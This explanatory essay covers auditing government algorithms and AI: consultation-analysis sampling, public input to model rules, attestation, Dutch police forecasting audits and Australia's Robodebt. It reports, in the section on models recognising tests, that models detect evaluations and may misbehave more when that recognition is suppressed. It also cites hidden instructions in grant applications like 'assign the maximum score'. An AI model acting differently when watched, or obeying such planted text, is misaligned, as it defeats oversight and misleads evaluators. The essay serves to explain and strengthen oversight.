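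The Incubator checked whether Consult treated disabled people's replies differently. Its F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not, and reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of replies from each group. This is good evidence on disability, but it can't be extended to other groups or tools. The Department for Transport uses its own system, which assigns a theme only if a majority of language models agree on it. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that a December 2025 study by the Alan Turing Institute found the department's system systematically less accurate for specific demographic groups. The institute also warned that language models may do worse on replies in poor English or slang.

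Rankings also depend on whom officials count. The water commission received 50,114 responses, and its own figures show that about 96% came through four campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) merged campaign replies with the rest when the questions matched and reported the others separately. Its experts read long submissions from companies and regulators individually. These are reasonable choices, but different ones would have produced a different order of themes. AI-written submissions could make the problem worse. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests limiting each citizen to one contribution, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

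### What 300 replies can show

Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every reply, which would save most of the remaining work. They would then need to know how much they could learn from checking only a sample.

Suppose Consult has sorted 10,000 replies, and an auditor reads 300 chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. (A quick way to get this bound is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

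Now suppose that 50 of the 10,000 people warned that new charging points would block the pavement for wheelchairs, and Consult filed all 50 replies under "general opposition". The overall error rate is only 0.5%, well within the auditor's bound, but the summary omits their warning. The chance that none of the 50 is in the auditor's sample of 300 is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. The auditor would need to read about 600 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

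The Incubator drew up the Pathways to Work themes before the consultation closed, so it later checked 200 replies to each question in case late replies had raised new points. It got an F1 score of 0.849. A sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no example of a view held by 1 person in 200.

Auditors can find more errors by looking where they are likely. They could search for words such as "wheelchair" and read every match, or check extra replies from people with disabilities. They could also sample catch-all categories such as "No Reason Given". If 25 of the 50 warnings were among 1,000 replies with that label, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them less than once in a thousand tries. A targeted sample exaggerates the overall error rate, so auditors still need a random sample of all replies to estimate it.

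Auditors can also alter replies and run them through the system again, much as testers do with benefit claims. If an auditor rewrites a reply in broken English without changing its meaning, the system should find the same themes.

### Showing people how their replies were read

The person who wrote a reply knows what she meant, so a department could send her a link that shows the themes assigned to her reply and lets her object. If 5% of the 50 wheelchair respondents checked, on average two or three would see the error, and the chance of at least one doing so would be about 92%. Unlike a voter who thinks a machine changed her vote, a respondent could prove the error, because anyone can compare her reply with the themes assigned to it.

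Campaigners would be more likely than others to check how their replies were labelled, and some people would demand extra themes to increase their influence. Officials would therefore have to use objections as prompts to reread similar replies, rather than just correct the complainants' labels.

Dembrane, a European product, already offers something similar for group discussions. It records and analyses conversations while participants are still in the room and can challenge its interpretation, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). The Consult evaluations describe checks by officials but none by respondents.

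Consult's code is public, but outsiders also need the replies to rerun an analysis. Canada's government used four commercial models to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy, along with 32 papers from an expert group. It published the papers but not the public's responses. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the papers with the official summary and concluded that the summary had softened the experts' warnings about slow procurement and lack of capital. He relied partly on his own AI summaries, so his reading also needs checking, but anyone can check it against the papers. The public respondents cannot check the government's account of what they said in the same way.

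### A constitution from a thousand Americans

When an AI developer asks the public for rules, it has to turn people's opinions into written rules and then get a model to follow them. Errors can occur at either step.

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

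The researchers favoured statements that were popular across different groups of voters. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, then scores each statement roughly by multiplying together its support in each group. Suppose 70% of participants are in one group and 30% in another. A statement with 90% support in the first group and 40% in the second scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42 and ranks higher, despite having less support overall (65% compared with 75%). This method protects the smaller group, but a simple majority vote would have produced a different constitution.

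The researchers then removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training. "The AI should not be biased" might become "Choose the response that is least biased." During training, a model picked the response in each pair that better fitted a principle, and the researchers used those choices to adjust the final model.

The researchers compared the model trained on the public's principles with one trained the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in nine social categories on a test of stereotypes. These results suggest that public input didn't make the model worse, but they don't show how often it followed each of the public's principles, which a participant would want to know.

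The researchers published the constitution, so outsiders could compare it with the statements participants had voted for. The participants did not vote on the merged and rewritten text and had no procedure for demanding changes. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

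### OpenAI's survey of its own rules

OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. When it released an updated version in February 2025, OpenAI was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States.

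Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI then gave a reasoning model the Spec and had it rank the same responses. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

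The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so the ranker might have agreed with people whatever the Spec said. Running the ranker again with no Spec, or with one containing the opposite rules, would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec. The figure also doesn't measure whether ChatGPT follows the Spec in real conversations.

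OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept whatever made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response if the survey grew much larger.

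OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, products in development and risks such as mass political manipulation. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had good reason to be cautious, since participants judged single conversations and never saw the trade-offs. But it did not take the final proposals back to the participants, which it lists as a limitation of the study. Asking even 100 of them whether the proposals reflected what they meant would have directly tested the weakest step.

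OpenAI published the survey data, so other researchers can look for views that the proposals left out. It promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. Participants can criticise the result like anyone else, but the company decides whether to change it.

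### Proof of which model ran

A developer could publish one set of rules and run a model with another, or an agency could test one version of a tool and then use a cheaper one. *Remote attestation* can expose such substitutions. It relies on processors that can isolate a program so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter its data.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The agency first hashes the application, strips out hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model such as "assign the maximum score", and records anything suspicious. The processor then loads the model, the scoring rules and the instructions, and computes a hash of them, called a measurement. It signs the measurement together with a fresh number supplied by the checker, so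 that nobody can reuse an old report. After the model scores the application, the protected program signs the result along with the hashes of the application and a timestamp.

An auditor can compare the measurement with the one for the approved version to see whether the agency changed anything. Applicants never see the scoring rules, so they can't tailor their applications to them. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle provide similar assurance without trust in the chip manufacturer, but Bicakci thinks they require too much computation for models of this size.

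A department could use the same method for a consultation by giving each respondent a signed record that the approved version of Consult, with the published list of themes, had processed her exact words. The record would be just as valid if the model had filed her warning about wheelchairs under "general opposition". Bicakci says explicitly that attestation doesn't show that a decision is fair or correct. It also doesn't stop an operator from running a model ten times and keeping the answer it likes best, unless the system also logs every run and prevents the operator from deleting the entries.

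### Models that recognise tests

Attestation can confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested, but the model may still behave differently in use than it did in testing. In a 2025 study led by Joe Needham, researchers gave models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The same year, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be being tested in about 13% of transcripts from the company's automated checks. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

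In early 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model often referred to being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

These figures come from different models and methods, so they don't form a trend. Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. But the figures do make a good test result weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. If a chatbot passes an auditor's test of 500 obviously artificial questions about political neutrality, it may still answer real users differently.

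Sorting consultation replies is less vulnerable because an auditor can wait until Consult has labelled every reply before drawing the sample, just as election auditors choose ballots after officials have committed to the totals. The replies would contain no sign of which ones the auditor will read. For a public chatbot, the equivalent is a random sample of real conversations, with names removed. The developer holds those conversations, and an outside auditor can read them only if the developer agrees or the law requires it.

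## Audit offices, ombudsmen and regulators

Several kinds of public body have a right to examine how an operator works. A government agency, for example, usually can't refuse its national audit office, whereas an AI company can refuse to show outsiders its users' conversations. The table compares these bodies, mostly using Dutch bodies and European Union law as examples.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it may see | Can it start unasked? | What it can order | Must the operator reply? |
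|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit office (Netherlands Court of Audit) | The government, from a shortlist by the lower house | Central government's records and systems | Yes | Nothing; it recommends | Ministers normally respond, and the Court prints the response |
| Ombudsman (Dutch National Ombudsman) | The lower house | Agencies' files and officials' explanations | Yes | Nothing; it recommends | Yes, with reasons if it rejects a recommendation |
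| Data-protection authority | Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body | Personal data, and any information it needs for its task | Yes | Changes to the use of personal data, or an end to it | Yes, though it can go to court |
| Electoral commission | Usually parliament or the government | The whole count, if it runs the election | Yes | Corrections and recounts, where electoral law allows | It is often the operator itself |
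| Election observers (OSCE ODIHR) | The organisation that sends them | What the host country lets them see | Only if invited | Nothing | No legal duty |
| Parliamentary committee (Dutch lower house) | The house, from its own members | What ministers disclose; sworn testimony in a formal inquiry | Yes | Nothing directly | Ministers must answer, with narrow exceptions |

Only the data-protection authority can routinely order another body to stop using a system, and its powers are limited to personal data. It might be able to do little about a benefit program that handles a tenant's data lawfully but applies the wrong income rule. An audit office or ombudsman could examine that rule but only recommend that the agency change it. Australia's ombudsman reported on Robodebt in 2017, for example, but the agency kept averaging people's incomes until November 2019.

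Electoral commissions are a weak check on their own software. In New South Wales, the commission ran the count, published the specification and paid the people who certified both.

### What the Dutch auditors look for

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an audit office and doesn't try cases. Every year it audits the ministries' annual reports, covering spending, operational management and policy results (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit, on conference Better Algorithms*). Its work came to include algorithms because ministries increasingly use them to carry out policy.

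The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) wrote one in consultation with many government organisations. The resulting framework has five perspectives. The next table gives a typical weakness under each and applies it to the invented housing supplement.

| Perspective | Typical weakness | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | The agency and its supplier never agreed who is responsible for what | Nobody at the agency is responsible for the definition of "income" |
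| Model and data | Nobody checks the results for errors or bias | Nobody tested a claim with child maintenance |
| Privacy | The agency never assessed the consequences for people's data | The program stores more about the tenant's family than it needs |
| IT management | The agency doesn't know who has access | A former contractor can still change the rules |
| Ethics | People can't understand a decision or find out where to object | The award letter gives only the total |

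For each risk, the auditors ask what the organisation has done to control it, and rate those measures effective, partly effective or ineffective. They are checking the process, so an agency could have good access controls, clear contracts and a completed privacy assessment and still wrongly count maintenance as income. A proper check under "model and data" ought to reveal the error, however.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that agencies designed their algorithms more around the government's interests than those of citizens. It also found that people could analyse the algorithms it examined, so officials had little excuse for treating them as black boxes.

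### Nine algorithms, three passes

In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* applied the framework to nine systems then in use, each from a different organisation. Three met all the basic requirements.

| Operator | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
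| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreigner is already registered | Failed: outsourced without agreement on responsibilities |
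| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed: outsourced in the same way, and unable to verify the results itself |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get Covid support | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awards housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

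Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Such a gap can affect many people. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that the benefits department's software calculates €15.8 billion a year in benefits for 5.7 million households. Anyone with unnoticed access to the software's rules could change what those households receive.

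The passport case shows why contracts matter. The identity office relied on software to judge whether photographs were good enough, and could not independently check those judgements. If the software rejected photographs of people with dark skin more often, the office might never have found out.

The Court picked systems that affected many people or carried a high risk, so the three passes don't show that a third of all Dutch government algorithms are sound. The auditors examined the precautions around each system, so a system could fail without its decisions being wrong.

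In her reply, the Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action and an update to parliament before the summer. But she replied as the coordinator of digital policy, and other ministers were in charge of the police and the migration service. The Netherlands Court of Audit called those two organisations' responses "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict what the state secretary intended.

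The Court did not want agencies to just switch off their algorithms. After the Social Insurance Bank switched off another algorithm, which assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The government also began work on common rules for using algorithms and told the Tweede Kamer that they would draw on the Court's framework. Progress elsewhere was slow. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the Dutch data-protection authority complained in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since a parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms had played a key part. The scandal had brought down the government in 2021.

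### Why the police stopped forecasting crime

The police algorithm in the audit was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which divided a police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* explains that, for each type of crime, the software counted the incidents in and around each square over 12 weeks and the known suspects living nearby. It then estimated the probability of another incident from these counts using logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

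Suppose the method gave this formula for burglary (the weights are invented):

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.5 × incidents − 0.3 × suspects)).

A square with three burglaries and no known suspects nearby would have a probability of about 8%. With two known suspects, it would be 13%. The police team would see the riskiest squares on a map and could send more patrols there.

The Court was concerned that police had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily in the past. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, which would raise the forecast and bring still more patrols. The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, replied that the system relied mainly on citizens' crime reports, which don't depend on where officers patrol. Her answers to members of parliament appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022).

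Her reply answers part of the concern, but she later acknowledged that residents of one neighbourhood may report more readily than those of another. The count of known suspects is also a problem, because the police decide whom to investigate. If they had looked harder for burglars in one neighbourhood, a square there could score 13% when a similar square elsewhere scored 8%. Only a test of the actual forecasts could show how much this mattered, and the Court had found that the police weren't testing for bias.

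The minister kept the system running. She pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's precautions fully effective and had said the police had taken most of the others but hadn't documented them well enough. She also quoted the justice inspectorate, which had looked at the code in 2021 and found it clear and well written. Readable code is easier to check, but the inspectorate had given no opinion on the Court's concerns.

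In November 2022, the minister objected that the Court had applied the wrong law, because it had judged CAS against the EU's general data-protection rules and police data come under a separate Dutch act. According to her answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), the police had concluded that the act didn't require a data-protection assessment for CAS, partly because a system in use for ten years was not new technology. In June, however, she had said that the police developed it in 2014. Her objection may be right about the privacy finding, but it has no bearing on the missing bias checks, which the police needed whichever privacy law applied.

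By then, 160 police teams were using CAS against burglary and 71 against nuisance by young people. The police nevertheless started an impact assessment, which they considered voluntary, began research on detecting bias, and blocked incoming data on residents' ethnic background, which they said they had never fed into the model. After 2022 they also stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income.

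The police ended CAS in December 2025, about three and a half years after the audit. The decision became public in February 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde*, which carries a report by the news agency ANP, quotes the police as saying the system's practical value was unclear because it had no clear goals or measurable criteria for success. The report also mentions the Court's 2022 findings, so a reader could easily infer that they led to the decision.

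The official explanation doesn't support that inference. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), a new justice minister, David van Weel, said that the police had begun tightening their checks on algorithms a year and a half earlier, which would be around autumn 2024. He said that CAS didn't meet the newer standards and that the police had judged that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth, but he did not mention the audit.

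The audit may still have contributed indirectly. Van Weel said the police had altered the algorithm several times, partly because of concerns others had raised, and the newer standards may be partly based on the Court's framework. The police's evaluation would show whether they are. On the published evidence, the audit led to better precautions, but the police stopped using CAS because they couldn't show it worked.

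A journalistic investigation got a much quicker result with another police algorithm, RTI-G, which scored individuals on how likely they were to become violent. The police could then stop and search them more often or confiscate their expensive belongings. DutchNews.nl's *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023) reports that the police dropped RTI-G within the week after the website Follow the Money published experts' criticism of it in August 2023. RTI-G was probably harder to defend than CAS because it targeted named people. The press had also covered the audit of CAS, so publicity alone can't explain the difference.

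Crime forecasting also continues in the Netherlands. The city of Heerlen is building a new system with €5 million from the EU and plans to test it until spring 2028, according to *KI-Vorhersagemodelle*, an article by the German news site Netzpolitik.

### Registers and impact assessments

The audit of nine systems did not show how many others there were. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433, of which 167 were experiments and 141 were no longer in use. The organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, as with CAS, they didn't know whether the system was doing what they had hoped, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand.

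Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the national Algorithm Register. The 433 include experiments and abandoned systems, which perhaps matter less. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026) reports that 120 were in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the public could look up fewer than one in five of the systems in use.

A register gives outsiders a place to start. From the CAS entry, a resident can learn what data the police used, which law they relied on and whom to contact. A researcher could notice the count of known suspects and ask how much it affected the forecasts. The entry mentions a human-rights impact assessment but not its results, so a reader can't tell what risks the police found.

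Somebody also has to read the entries. The police updated the entry for CAS on 12 December 2025, and it lists December 2025 as the system's end date. When the newspaper NRC reported in late February that the police had quietly dropped the system, that information had apparently been available for more than two months.

Operators classify their own systems. The Dutch register has categories for high-risk algorithms, other algorithms with a significant impact, and the rest. The police put CAS in the last group, so someone who searched only for high-risk systems would have missed it. The police could argue that CAS scored places rather than people. But the Court's survey found that organisations have an incentive to choose a low category, because EU law imposes more duties on high-risk systems.

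Since 2024, British government departments have had to describe, in similar records, algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. They had published 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025).

Canada puts more weight on assessment before use. A federal department that wants to automate all or part of a decision about a member of the public must first answer a questionnaire about the system. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. In November 2025, Canada published its first register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries, many for internal tools that do not need this assessment.

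Neither the British nor the Canadian figure is a compliance rate, which would require knowing how many systems should have had a record or an assessment, including those that departments failed to report. The Dutch Court came closer by compiling its own list and comparing it with the register, but it too relied on what the organisations disclosed.

### Twelve audit offices and one EU law

Most audit offices have yet to examine individual algorithms as closely as the Dutch did. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices, brought together offices from 12 countries under Israel's leadership. The Netherlands did not take part. The participating offices chose nine topics by vote and wrote more than 92 questions, which they worked through between May 2024 and December 2025.

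The topics included national strategies, budgets, guidelines, computing capacity, information security and staff. All 12 countries said they had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines for using AI, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Every country was short of AI experts. Many governments reported productivity gains from their projects, but they didn't consistently monitor the results. Their targets often concerned efficiency more than service quality or risks.

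The joint audit compared national preparations and did not test systems' decisions. Its answers help a parliament judge whether its government is prepared, but they don't show whether the software got a benefit claimant's award right. The audit offices had different mandates, and not all of them could get answers to every question. Publication of the national audit was still unconfirmed for five of the 12 countries.

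The EU's AI Act will require more of individual systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the most important duties. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain uses, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
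| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, including many in benefits, policing, migration and the courts | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble the Court's framework and cover risk management, data quality, documentation, registration, human oversight, accuracy and security. Many public bodies will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so some may run for years without meeting the requirements.

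The Act also leaves out a lot of ordinary government software. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. That generally excludes benefit programs that only follow rules written by people, such as the one that counted the tenant's maintenance as income. National audit offices can examine such programs without having to decide whether they are AI. Three of the nine systems in the Dutch audit failed because of weak IT controls, which can be as dangerous in simple software as in AI.

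### When an audit makes a bad system look good

*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a policy paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, warns that a poor audit gives false assurance and can even excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. Such an audit gives the operator credit for being inspected without requiring it to fix anything.

Vague standards make audits easier to pass. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor, who compares the company's conduct with its own goals. Those goals are not necessarily demanding. Google once submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times during the same period. The Dutch framework is much better in this respect, since the Netherlands Court of Audit published its questions in advance. Even so,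 the police could dispute which privacy law should apply, and settling that before the audit would have removed one of their main objections.

An auditor paid by the operator may hesitate to offend a client, though the evidence on this is less clear than critics suggest. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil-rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report two years later was scathing, calling some of the company's decisions on posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". The audit still failed as a means of accountability because the company had not committed to act on the findings, and its chief operating officer announced that it would adopt only some of the recommendations. The audit also covered only the United States, while critics were raising serious concerns about Facebook's conduct elsewhere.

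An operator that pays for an audit can also influence what the auditor examines, for example by keeping a troublesome system out of the contract. The Dutch Court of Audit chose the nine systems it audited, and the police could neither exclude CAS nor withhold the result from parliament. A less costly safeguard is to have someone other than the operator set the standard. The NPD, a network of Dutch public agencies, used interior ministry money to commission a study of the software that such agencies use to select cases for checks. The researchers started from five safeguards written by the data-protection authority rather than by the agencies.

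The Court's independence didn't stop the minister from using its audit to defend CAS. She accurately cited the 23 precautions the Court had rated effective and its finding that the police used no variables that encouraged discrimination. But the Court had also said that it couldn't determine whether the selection criteria had been discriminatory without examining the algorithm more deeply. A member of parliament who heard only what the minister cited might have concluded that the Court had tested CAS for discrimination and cleared it.

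An audit office can make such selective quotation harder by stating on the first page what it did not test. It could also test outcomes. For CAS, auditors might have compared forecasts with later crime reports in each neighbourhood. If the system predicted 100 burglaries in each of two areas and residents reported 95 in one and 60 in the other, the police would have had to explain the difference. Uneven reporting would complicate the comparison, so the auditors would also need a source that doesn't depend on police records, such as a survey of crime victims.

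An operator may also go on citing an audit after changing the system. The police removed the neighbourhood statistics from CAS within months of the Court's report, so by 2023 the report described an earlier version. The change was probably an improvement, but a reader of the old report would have had no way of knowing about it. Auditors can record a hash of the version they examined, and the law can require a new check whenever the operator changes the rules, the data sources or the model in a way that could affect decisions. A full audit after every update would be unrealistic for AI systems that a supplier updates every few weeks. An agency could instead rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and call the auditors back if the results changed.

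The German Marshall Fund's paper proposes that every audit scheme specify who may conduct an audit, what the auditor examines, why, and how. It also recommends qualified auditors, guaranteed access to data and common standards that make audits comparable. Audits would produce better findings under these proposals, but operators could still ignore those findings, as the Facebook case showed.

Dutch law already sets a deadline for official responses to reviews of large government IT projects. When the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, an advisory body, reviewed the police's new financial system, its covering letter, *Aanbieding advies project Financieel Management Systeem (FMS+)*, started a four-week period within which both houses of parliament had to receive the advice and an official response. A similar rule for audits of algorithms could require the operator to accept or reject each finding and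 set a date for each repair. Parliament would then have had a date by which to ask for the results of the CAS bias check.

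## Complaints, appeals and reports from inside

Audit offices examine only a few of the systems that governments run. When nobody audits a system, its operator can still learn of a fault if the people it affects complain to the agency or appeal to a tribunal, or if the staff who work with it warn a manager. A report can get lost in any of these channels.

Suppose the housing agency's program underpays 10,000 tenants because it counts child maintenance as income. The table follows their cases, using invented rates.

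| Stage | Share that get through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The program underpays a tenant | | 10,000 |
| She realises that the program got her award wrong | 30% | 3,000 |
| She complains or appeals | 10% | 300 |
| Staff record that the dispute is about maintenance | 50% | 150 |
| Someone recognises her case as one of many | 10% | 15 |
| The case reaches someone who can change the rule | 20% | 3 |

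No single rate looks scandalous on its own, but together they let through only 3 cases in 10,000. A manager who hears of three complaints in a year could easily conclude that the program works well.

The last two stages are the easiest for an agency to improve. It can do little about tenants who hate filling in forms, but it can have a clerk collect the 150 correctly recorded complaints and send them together to the official in charge of the rule.

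### Why the worst affected may stay silent

The people an error harms most may be the least able to appeal it. A tenant with savings and a lawyer friend can spend an afternoon disputing a missing €100, but someone who lost her home because of missing money may have no address for the agency's letters, and someone who is seriously ill may not open them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into Australia's unlawful welfare debts, recommended that the welfare agency allow for people who move around, live in remote areas or can't use computers, and that it avoid language that adds to the shame of receiving benefits. In December 2016, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had gone on national television and told people with debts that "you may end up in prison", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).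 People who suspect they may have filled in a form wrongly are unlikely to appeal after such a threat.

Under Robodebt, people who didn't respond to the department often ended up paying. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that the department assumed it had overpaid them and could then deduct the debt from their benefits or take their tax refunds. Its accounts might show someone steadily repaying money she had never owed.

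### How averaging created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a way to find people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. The benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the welfare department used the tax office's annual figures.

Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight.

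Suppose, using simplified figures, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus half of any income above A$200. With an income of A$1,000, Mia would have been entitled to only 600 − ½ × (1,000 − 200) = A$200. The program therefore calculates that she received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. A 10% "recovery fee" raises the debt to A$5,720, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but she claimed no benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

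The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford points out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, the department also used data from the tax office, but compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious cases and often asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, Mia had to disprove the program's figure herself. The scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

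Officials had good reason to expect errors. According to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the department compared debts calculated by averaging with manual calculations in 2014, and just over 95% differed, though that percentage doesn't show by how much. That December, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging.

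### Four kinds of warning

By the end of 2016, so many people had publicly criticised the debts that the department paused the scheme in January. But according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department treated the complaints mainly as problems with users' experience of the online system. In the table above, the complaints failed at the recording stage, because a clearer website would still have shown Mia the wrong debt.

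Staff had also objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director, Tenille Collins, who in 2014 expressed reservations about the lack of testing. In January 2017, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that the way it assessed income hadn't changed. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker, wrote back that Campbell was "being misled". Taylor told the inquiry that the department hadn't taken her concerns seriously. In 2024, the public service commissioner found that Campbell had breached her duties 12 times, including by failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers' complaints, according to The New Daily (2024).

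Tribunal members identified the legal problem most precisely. In March 2017, Terry Carney of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions. The department didn't attend, and its written reply skipped two of them.

Carney's ruling cancelled one person's debt. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier welfare decisions, and the department didn't mention the ruling in later cases. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it, according to Kyrou. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018, an internal recommendation opposed one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".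 The official in charge of internal reviews later admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman seemed best placed to scrutinise the scheme because he could investigate without waiting for a complaint. In April 2017, he concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and it resumed. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the department responsible for welfare policy, had intentionally misled him. According to the Royal Commission, she didn't mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January 2017. The Ombudsman later received that advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal.

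He might still have caught the error by recalculating a random sample of debts from people's payslips, which would have depended far less on the department's honesty.

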